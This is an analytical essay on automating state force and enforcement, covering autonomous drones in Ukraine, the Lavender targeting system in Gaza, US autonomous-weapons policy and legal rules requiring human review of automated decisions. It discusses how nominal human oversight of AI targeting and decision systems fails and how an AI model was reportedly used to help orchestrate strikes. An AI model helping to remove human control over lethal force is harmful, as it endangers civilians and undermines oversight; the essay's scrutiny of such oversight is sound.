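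Early drones that locked onto targets automatically were unreliable. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved and hit a pile of debris. The Russian and Ukrainian armies turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. The cable preserves the pilot's veto, because the pilot can turn the drone away until the moment of impact if a child walks into the picture. The pilot can't do this with a drone that has locked on and lost contact.

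On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, calls the drone fully autonomous. According to The Insider's narrower summary of the same investigation, operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software chose a target by itself only in the final stretch. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a nearby building and never reached them. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and from specialists who examined the wreckage, and Russia has not confirmed it.

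This drone fits the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, because nobody approved the specific object it attacked. But the people who launched it had already decided to bomb a petrol station, and any of them could have refused. Software would weaken soldiers' ability to refuse much more if operators sent drones to a whole district and let them search for targets there.

### Ground robots

Ukraine's ground robots mostly carry ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. *Robots at work* (2026), by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports more than 25,000 such trips in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and about 112,000 in the year to early September. Small Wars Journal puts the robots' share of front-line logistics at roughly 80%, but that figure is hard to check because nobody publishes a count of soldiers' trips on foot or by lorry. The ministry also signed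 contracts in 2026 for more than 22,000 robots, almost twice as many as in all of 2025.

More robots have so far meant more crews. United24 Media's *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year* (2026) reports that the number of units operating ground robots rose from 117 to 230 between January and May. Missions rose to 14,059 a month over the same period, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), so each unit carried out about 64 missions in January and 61 in May. The ministry doesn't say how many people each unit has, but these figures give no evidence that a crew could do more with the same labour.

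The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* reports that some robots can drive up to a dugout, open fire and withdraw, and that the Ukrainian firm DevDroid has added software that helps operators spot enemy soldiers at longer range. One armed robot costing between $10,000 and $30,000 held a position that would otherwise have needed infantry. Press reports said it did so for 45 days, with reloading and light maintenance about every 48 hours. Battery life and ammunition limit these machines, and learning to operate them is harder than it looks, according to Small Wars Journal.

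### The people behind the machines

The number of people needed for each machine varies widely. The first figure in the table comes from the US Air Force in 2011, the second from President Volodymyr Zelensky, and the third from a Ukrainian officer who spoke to The Wall Street Journal in 2025. The third figure describes a typical Ukrainian crew.

| Operation | Machines | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
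| American Predator patrol, 24 hours | 1 aircraft in the air at a time | 168, including mechanics and video analysts |
| Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases, June 2025 | 117 drones | 117 pilots, plus those who smuggled the drones into Russia |
| Attack with swarm software | Usually 3 drones | 3, instead of 9 without the software |
| Ordinary small attack drone | 1 drone in the air at a time | Usually 2 to 4 |

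Swarm software cuts the crew by two-thirds because the drones decide among themselves when each one strikes. People still choose the target area, fit the explosives and charge the batteries. Crews also change radio frequencies and software as the enemy's jamming changes, sometimes within weeks. Most crews in Ukraine want to stop an invasion, so they have little reason to refuse. The war therefore shows how much labour the machines need, but very little about how crews would behave if they objected to the cause.

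Suppliers can also refuse to cooperate. In September 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, for a naval drone attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine had the drones and crews but could not control the drones there without Starlink. Component makers have less control over who uses their products. The wreckage in Zaporizhzhia contained an Nvidia computer, although Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia in 2022.

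### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known evidence on how long officers take to approve a target comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers about a system called Lavender and published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Lavender used data such as people's contacts and phone use to score how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza. A separate system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

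Some officers reportedly approved a target in about 20 seconds. *The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, notes that in practice the human decision could come down to confirming that the target was male. According to Abraham's sources, the army went ahead even though a sample check had found that about 10% of the names were wrong.

The Israeli army disputed this account, saying it didn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. According to Outlook India, Israel says that human analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. Both sides agree that a person approved each attack, but they disagree about how much that person examined. Records of how long each approval took and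 how many targets the officers rejected would settle much of the argument, but the army has not published any.

If Abraham's sources are right, the review was nominal. In 20 seconds an officer can notice that a phone now belongs to a woman, but cannot check whether a man is a militant or a civil defence worker who calls militants as part of his job. Review time also determines how many willing officers an army needs. At 20 seconds per name, one officer working eight hours a day could approve 37,000 names in 26 days. At half an hour per name, the same list would take 100 officers 23 days. Quick reviews therefore give officers less information on which to base a refusal, and make refusals easier to work around, because a single willing colleague can replace anyone who objects.

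In 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200, the Israeli military unit that intercepts communications, publicly refused to take part in surveillance of Palestinians in the occupied territories, and the unit carried on without them. But the army still relied on mass cooperation for its ground war in Gaza, and called up roughly 300,000 reservists in October 2023.

### A thousand attacks in a day

In the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran in 2026, the AI model Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That is an average of one every 86 seconds. But many teams work at once, and planners may have prepared the targets long before, so the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target.

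In the early days of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base in the Iranian city of Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The military's information reportedly still labelled the school as a military facility. Public reports don't establish whether AI helped choose the target. Even a careful reviewer might have approved the strike if he had seen only the outdated label. Some targeting experts therefore want more automation at this step, such as a program that compares each target with public maps and alerts a person when they disagree, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV republished.

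### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense first issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the 2012 version neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and the 2023 revision did not change that.

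Instead, the directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the forces can use them. Several kinds are exempt, including weapons whose operator chooses the targets, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles or drones. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. The directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force, but not cyber operations or unarmed machines such as surveillance drones.

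In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a new edition of its targeting doctrine. According to a Bloomberg report on NDTV, the doctrine describes a shift from humans initiating actions, the current practice, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". This would move the operator from in the loop to on the loop, so an attack would go ahead if he hesitated. The passage appears in a chapter on the future and doesn't change how the forces must work now. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight.

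A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official didn't say which decisions count as critical. Another official told NOTUS that Directive 3000.09 says a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive contains no such requirement.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell on 3 September, but by early December there was no public sign of the update. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid rewrite could put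 American troops and allies at risk. He asked what the Pentagon would do if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their own judgement. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the last revision, was less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he would still like Congress to write the human role into law.

The memorandum covers refusal by companies more than refusal by soldiers. It directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. It came after Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to let the Pentagon remove its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A contract clause can make a supplier's refusal illegal, but the government would still need staff who could run the system without the supplier's help.

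An audit suggests that the Pentagon's staff do not always follow its guidelines for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Only three of the ten posts in the office that teaches the guidelines were filled.

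### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. The plan calls for a nominee for commander by 7 January and an initial capability by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Vincent writes that a new command needs legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create it if he notifies Congress, but that its proposed powers over budgets and purchasing may need a new law. The Pentagon also wants nearly $55 billion for a group working on autonomous warfare, but Congress had not approved the money by mid-October, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new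 autonomous warfare group*.

One of the first tasks for the command's planners is to create careers for robotics specialists. The memo Vincent obtained gave them until early December to instruct the services on these career fields, and the Army plans to expand its own. At first, these specialists will be much harder to replace than riflemen, so a refusal by a few hundred of them could matter more than a refusal by a battalion of riflemen. A single command would also make it easier for one commander to use or withhold the whole drone fleet.

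### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026.

Before the meeting began, Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wanted an immediate mandate, leading to a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. By the coalition's count, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, and in October 163 states had backed a call for negotiations at the United Nations. The Turkish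 broadcaster A News reported that the United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate for binding rules. China has supported negotiations in this forum and says that weapons must remain under human control. India opposes a blanket ban.

The conference gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an "instrument". The experts will recommend in 2028 whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", according to A News. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross called the decision a missed opportunity. Supporters of a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, but the main military powers might then stay away.

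Even a binding protocol would do little to protect protesters. A 2001 amendment extended the convention to civil wars, for states that accept it, but excluded riots and isolated acts of violence. A government that used autonomous weapons against a demonstration could therefore claim that the convention didn't apply.

### From the battlefield to the streets at home

Before a government could use battlefield systems on its own citizens, several things would have to change, including the targets the software recognises. A drone trained to find tanks would find no targets in a city square. On much of the Ukrainian front, anyone who moves is probably a soldier, but that is not true on a shopping street, so the government would need a system that picks out individuals. Gaza is the closest precedent, because Israel has long controlled the population registry there and can intercept much of the phone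 traffic. Most governments have better records on their own people than on any foreign enemy, so a lack of data would probably not stop them.

Killing would also have to serve the ruler's purpose. The Lowy Institute reports Fedorov's claim that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered during one winter because of Ukraine's unmanned systems. They gave up because they expected to die otherwise, and human soldiers still had to take them prisoner. The same fear could make a crowd scatter if people believed that the ruler would use armed drones. But scattering people doesn't detain them, and a ruler who wants workers and taxpayers can't treat a city as a battlefield for long.

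The army would also need orders and a legal justification. American law generally keeps the military out of policing, though the Insurrection Act lets the president make exceptions. Directive 3000.09 does not distinguish between force used abroad and at home. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States, according to NOTUS, but the Senate had not voted on it by June.

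Myanmar's army has been able to attack its own population mostly from a distance, but it still needs soldiers to hold territory. After it seized power in 2021, thousands of soldiers and police deserted, and the generals relied heavily on air strikes, including one in April 2023 that killed more than 160 people in the village of Pazigyi. The bombing continued because too few pilots refused to take part. But aircraft could not garrison towns, so the army lost large areas to rebels and in February 2024 began enforcing conscription.

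A machine force would probably need fewer technicians to control its own population than to fight a war. Ukraine's drone crews must constantly adapt to a skilled enemy who jams their signals and shoots at their workshops, which unarmed protesters could do little to imitate. Drones used at home could also take off from ordinary police stations and recharge from the public grid. If the engineers walked out, the fleet might keep working against crowds for months, even though it would soon be useless against Russia.

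## Where does the law require a human to decide?

In many countries, a government that wanted to automate more of its fines, benefit decisions or arrests would have to change the law first. Laws keep a person involved in four ways. Some ban fully automated decisions. Others allow them only where an official would have had no choice to make. Others let a machine decide but give people a right to human review afterwards, and the strictest require a particular officer to sign. The table compares them by what happens if the official does nothing, because this determines whether an official's slowness or reluctance can still weaken an order.

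| Rule | Main examples | If the official does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on solely automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, Article 11 of its police data directive | No sanction, unless a law makes an exception |
| Permission for rule-bound cases | Section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act | The sanction goes ahead if the rules leave no discretion |
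| Right to human review afterwards | Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The sanction stands |
| Officer who must sign | American camera-ticket laws, the EU's two-person check on face recognition | No sanction |

### The European ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

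This wording left it unclear whether people had to invoke the right before it protected them, and whether an organisation could escape the article by having a clerk click a button. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, calls the word "solely" a long-standing concern.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) addressed both doubts in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision because the bank drew strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports the court's observation that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases",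 even if bank staff were involved. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

Under the judgment, courts can detect nominal review by checking how closely outcomes follow the program's output. But the court set no percentage, and staff may agree with a program 99% of the time because it is nearly always right. A court would need to know what staff did when the program was wrong.

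The exception for decisions that a law authorises matters most for governments. The Netherlands has used it broadly. Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR lets organisations automate decisions needed for a legal duty or a public task, provided they don't profile people. Because a government with a parliamentary majority can pass such a law, Article 22 restrains it less than it restrains a bank, although courts can still strike down a law whose safeguards are too weak.

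The GDPR doesn't apply when police process data to prevent or prosecute crime. Article 11 of a separate 2016 directive requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decisions and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. There is no exception for consent, which a person in custody can hardly give freely. Article 11 also bans profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Because it covers only decisions, it doesn't stop police from automating surveillance and identification as long as an officer decides whom to stop.

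### The attempt to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also widen the contract exception. At present a bank may struggle to show that an automated refusal is "necessary" if a clerk could have made the same decision, but under the proposal that wouldn't matter.

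Member states have partly resisted the changes to Article 22. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop them. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes Article 22 as a right but brings back the wider contract exception. Under this draft, a human's ability to take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing" (the controller is the organisation responsible for the data).

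The Council agreed its position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The German objections that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

The wider contract exception would mostly affect people who apply for loans, insurance or jobs. It would have little effect on fines and benefits, which governments automate under the exception for decisions authorised by law. Police data rules could change later, because the June draft says the police directive should be adapted as necessary once the package is law.

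### Cases that leave nothing to decide

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act has allowed an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. A margin of judgement is an official's freedom to interpret a vague term, such as "reliable" when assessing an applicant. An authority could not fully automate a decision to close a restaurant as a danger to public health, because an official would have to weigh the danger against the harm to the owner.

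Tax assessment is the main use of automated administrative decisions in Germany. The German fiscal code lets the tax office issue an assessment by computer if there is no reason for an official to look at the case. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a designated field of the return, and an official must then consider what they wrote. The code also requires the tax office to pick some returns at random for a full check and to let officials select cases themselves.

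This approach takes away little of an official's lawful power to refuse, because an official who must apply a fixed rule cannot lawfully refuse. It does prevent unlawful leniency, such as deliberately losing a file. Legislators can also get around the restriction by rewriting the law to make a discretionary decision rule-bound, as the Dutch did with traffic fines in 1990.

Section 35a doesn't cover German speeding fines because the administrative procedure act excludes such offences. The law that governs them leaves prosecution to the authority's discretion. Germany also fines the driver rather than the owner, so somebody usually has to establish who was driving.

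### Review after the fact

Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced most of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may automate most significant decisions if it informs the person, considers their objections and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. A decision is solely automated under the act if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and a minister can specify by regulation what that means.

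The act makes a similar change for the police, who previously could make a solely automated decision only if a law required or authorised it. They can now also withhold the safeguards where, for instance, informing a suspect would harm an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable.

Moving human review to the end of the process greatly reduces the number of wrongful decisions a reviewer can stop. Suppose a system issues 1,000 wrongful penalties and 5% of the recipients complain. A reviewer who cancels every penalty she sees will cancel 50, and the other 950 will stand.

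The United States has no general federal law like Article 22, so challenges to automated decisions often rely on the Constitution, which forbids the government to take a person's liberty or property without "due process of law". Due process generally requires notice and a chance to be heard by an impartial decision-maker, but it doesn't require a human to make the initial decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh three things: how much the person stands to lose, how likely the procedure is to produce an error and how much another safeguard would help, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

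Judges don't put numbers on this balance, but an example shows the logic. If a city wrongly issues 5% of its $100 camera tickets, the average loss from error is $5 a ticket. Having an officer check each ticket, at $3 a ticket, is worthwhile only if the check catches more than 60% of the errors. The balance gives no weight to an officer's view that a ticket is correct but cruel.

Officials can face due process claims when an automated system penalizes people without a hearing. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed Michigan unemployment claimants whom the MiDAS software had accused of fraud to pursue such a claim.

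In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores produced by software when sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld his six-year prison sentence but ruled that a score must not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, that judges must give independent reasons for a sentence, and that reports containing scores must carry written warnings. A judge who wants to follow the score can easily meet these conditions, because almost any case offers other reasons for a long sentence.

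### The officer who must sign

Camera-ticket laws in many American states require an officer or a trained technician to review each violation. Utah allows speed cameras only when a police officer is present, which removes most of the labour saving. Two Florida cases show how hard it is to tell a real review from a nominal one. In *City of Hollywood v. Arem* (2014), an appeals court found that a camera company had in effect issued the ticket. The company chose which images the officer saw, and when he clicked "accept", its computer produced a citation with his signature. In *Jimenez v. State* (2018), the Florida Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in Aventura because the company sorted the images under the city's written instructions and an officer made the final decision.

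An officer's signature may not show that the officer reviewed the case. In 2011 Baltimore police acknowledged that up to 2,000 red-light tickets had gone out with the electronic signature of an officer who had already died.

Newer state laws apply the same idea to AI. Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when a report was drafted with AI and to have an officer check the facts and sign it. Washington State requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use face recognition for decisions with legal effects, and the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision. Maryland doesn't let a face match serve as the only basis for an arrest. But police can meet such a condition with weak evidence. In Detroit, software wrongly matched Robert Williams to a shoplifter, in a report stating that the match was not grounds for an arrest. Detectives then showed his photograph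 in a line-up to a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video. She picked him, and they arrested him in January 2020.

China's revised Administrative Penalty Law, in force since July 2021, regulates automated evidence more than automated decisions. Article 41 requires authorities to check the legality and technical quality of monitoring equipment, place it reasonably, mark it clearly and announce its location. They must also review each record, and can't base a penalty on one that is unreviewed or fails the review. Shanghai's traffic police discard many of their cameras' photographs on this basis. But Article 41 assigns the review to the "administrative organ", not to a named person, so an authority might argue that its software can do it. Article 42 is stricter, and requires at least two qualified officers to carry out a penalty case unless a law provides otherwise.

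Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many tools for policing, migration and public benefits. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and stop it. The Act also has a two-person rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or bodies. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national law can lift this rule for police, border and asylum authorities, the most likely users, by deeming it disproportionate.

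Article 14 isn't yet binding on the systems discussed here. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in the part of the Digital Omnibus adopted on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as policing and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery (Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*). The EU's data protection bodies had raised concerns about the delay (Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI*). Since February 2025, a narrower rule has required police to get prior authorisation to use live face recognition in public, and has barred them from making a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone.

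The act also leaves out software that only applies rules written by people. A program that compares a car's speed with the limit and prints a fine probably falls outside Article 14.

### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

All these laws assume that a person will catch at least some of the machine's errors. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's suggestion instead of checking, makes this less likely. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked 80 students to monitor a simulated flight. Half had only gauges, which were always accurate, and half also had a computer that told them when to act. When the computer missed an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When it recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

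The students had little training and nobody could get hurt, but professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The least experienced gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

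A second person may not help much. In a follow-up study published in 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found that two-person crews missed events and followed bad advice as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias made them follow bad advice less often, but they missed just as many events. The crews worked together, whereas the AI Act asks for two separate checks. If each reviewer independently confirmed 20% of false matches, both would confirm only 4%. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer can see the first one's answer, or if both look at the same blurred picture.

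Officials may not trust computers more than they trust people. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) asked 2,854 people in the Netherlands, 1,345 of them civil servants, to decide whether to renew a teacher's contract after reading a prediction of the teacher's performance. Participants followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This suggests that findings from cockpit studies don't necessarily apply to offices, but it doesn't show that human review is safe, since people can also defer too much to experts.

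Evidence from police work is thinner. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the London police's early trials of live face recognition. The software produced 42 matches, and officers rejected 16 of them as not credible. They stopped 22 people, 14 of whom were not the person the software had named. The officers often overruled the software, then, but still missed many of its errors. The software has since become much more accurate. In the Metropolitan Police's latest annual figures, about one alert in 200 was false. At that rate, an officer who checks ten alerts a week would see a false one about every five months and get little practice in questioning the software.

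### Overriding a machine that is right

Some officials freely override computer recommendations. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and made release without payment the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, calculated that judges would have immediately released about 90% of defendants without payment if they had followed the recommendations. They released 29% this way, and over time they returned to their old habits.

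These overrides often make decisions less accurate. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges and found that 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found better judgement at a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had corrupted some of the risk scores. Call workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the wrong scores. They had spoken to the callers, so they had information that the program lacked.

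Judges in Kentucky kept the power to override the rules and used it to hold people whom the rules would have released, so letting a human override an automated decision may lead to a harsher outcome.

### Citron's remedy and Green's objection

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, predicted many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She argued that automation breaks the two usual protections against arbitrary government. An agency normally has to announce a policy change and take comments, but a programmer who mistranslates a rule changes the policy without either. A person who loses a benefit is normally entitled to reasons and a hearing, but many systems keep no record of which rules produced the result. Her main example was Colorado's benefits system. Programmers had encoded more than 900 incorrect rules in it, and it made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions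 between 2004 and 2007.

Citron didn't think putting a person at the end of the process would be enough. She wanted systems to record the rules behind every decision, agencies to test the systems and publish their code, and hearing officers to learn how computers fail. An officer who relied on a computer's decision would have to explain in detail why. She also argued that agencies shouldn't automate decisions that depend on discretion, and German law later set a similar limit.

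Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people can't do the checking the policies require. Green also argues that the promise of checking makes governments and courts more willing to accept bad systems, and shifts blame from agency leaders and software makers to the person using the system. *Loomis* fits his argument because the Wisconsin court relied on the judge's independence to permit a score that the judge couldn't examine. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then have a chance to reject the algorithm.

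Weak review can still be better than none, as the lower error rate in Michigan's staff-assisted fraud cases suggests. Green's objection is strongest where the choice is between a reviewed system and no system, because the prospect of review may persuade a legislature to approve a system it would otherwise reject.

### Accuracy or refusal

These laws are meant to make decisions correct and fair, and none was written to let an official refuse an order that is lawful but wrong. Article 22 protects the person affected by the decision, so an official can't rely on it. Under Loomis, a judge must explain why they follow a score, but the ruling gives the judge no grounds to reject the sentencing law. Under section 35a, an official who refused on principle to impose a penalty fixed by rule would be breaking the law.

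Efforts to improve accuracy can also make it harder for reviewers to refuse to enforce. An agency that takes accuracy seriously will measure how often each reviewer overrides the software and question those who do so most. The same records would expose a reviewer who was quietly sparing people. Or an agency might conclude from the study of bail judges that most staff should lose the power to override.

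The AI Act comes closest to protecting overseers who refuse, because it requires that they have the authority and support to do their work. But it doesn't specify what happens to an overseer who rejects every match, and it doesn't explicitly protect her from dismissal. The EU's directive on platform work does protect people who override a platform's software, so someone who reviews Uber's decisions may one day have a clearer right to refuse than someone who reviews a police force's.

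Older law on public service deals with refusal more directly. A German federal official who thinks an order is illegal must tell his superior, and then the next superior up. If both confirm the order, he has to carry it out but is no longer personally responsible for it. He must still refuse if the act would violate human dignity or if he can recognise it as a crime. These rules protect only people who receive orders, so they do not apply when a government has a machine do the task instead.

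A signature requirement at least forces a government to find people willing to sign, but the government may not need many. If a country issues ten million fines a year and each takes one minute to review, about 95 full-time officers can approve them all. A government could find 95 willing people even if thousands refused. It could also change the law, as Britain did in 2025, so that it no longer needs most of those officers.

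## In what order will enforcement be automated, and how soon?

The order in which governments and firms automate enforcement depends mostly on whether the law or the limits of technology keep people in the job. A government with a parliamentary majority could remove human reviewers from camera fines within a year or two by changing the law. It could not replace the officers who make arrests this way, because no machine can yet do their work.

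Automation has gone furthest in surveillance and exclusion from accounts. Software finds faces, number plates and banned pictures, and on large platforms it often closes the account too. Rule-bound sanctions such as speeding fines come next, followed by attack in war, where software suggests targets and steers some drones at the end of their flight. Then come decisions that call for discretion, such as whether to excuse a debt or revoke a visa, where a person usually still has the final say. Arrest and crowd control come last. This order reflects how much of the work machines do now, not when they started. Dutch computers, for example, issued speeding fines years before face recognition was useful on streets.

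### Why some functions go first

Enforcement is easiest to automate when it only involves changing records. Suspending a user or issuing a fine changes an entry in a database, and software that can do this once can do it a million times at little extra cost. An arrest is physical, so every automated arrest needs a machine at the scene, which someone has to build, charge and repair.

Enforcement is also easier to automate when errors can be undone. A platform can restore a video and a tax office can refund a fine, so both can act first and correct mistakes later, though nobody can reverse a death. But reversibility speeds automation partly because people other than the enforcer bear the harm from mistakes, as Australia's Robodebt victims did for years.

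Automation is slower when the targets of enforcement resist. A driver can do little to stop a camera from reading his plate, but people struggle against arrest and soldiers jam drones.

Laws that require a human decision slow the automation of fines, benefits and police decisions much more than the automation of attacks in war. American policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, but many states require someone to approve each traffic camera ticket. These requirements delay automation but don't limit how far it can go, because legislators can remove them.

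Finally, military rivalry can speed up automation. An army whose enemy finds and strikes targets faster has to catch up or lose soldiers. Forethought expects this pressure to make armies adopt autonomous systems hastily, without adequate safeguards. Police forces face much less of it because they don't fight each other for territory.

### War and judgment out of order

Attack in war is being automated early, although most of these tests would put it near the end because it is physical, it can't be undone and the target fights back. Rivalry and an army's tolerance of failure outweigh those obstacles. Most of Ukraine's small attack drones missed before they had AI guidance, and the army sent more. A police robot that failed as often would be useless. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) lists cost, complexity, energy use, safety and poor training data as obstacles to humanoid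 robots, but describes cheap autonomous systems that cope with jamming as already changing warfare. Haiti's lethal police drones are also consistent with the role of rivalry, because the gangs that held most of the capital were a military rival.

Discretionary judgment is a less obvious exception. In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency arranged for a Google language model to read transcripts of appeal hearings and recommend a decision to the official in charge. A court in Shenzhen began using a language model that year to help judges draft rulings. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so that it could revoke their visas. Many people had expected such work to be automated late, because it requires weighing circumstances that no rule lists.

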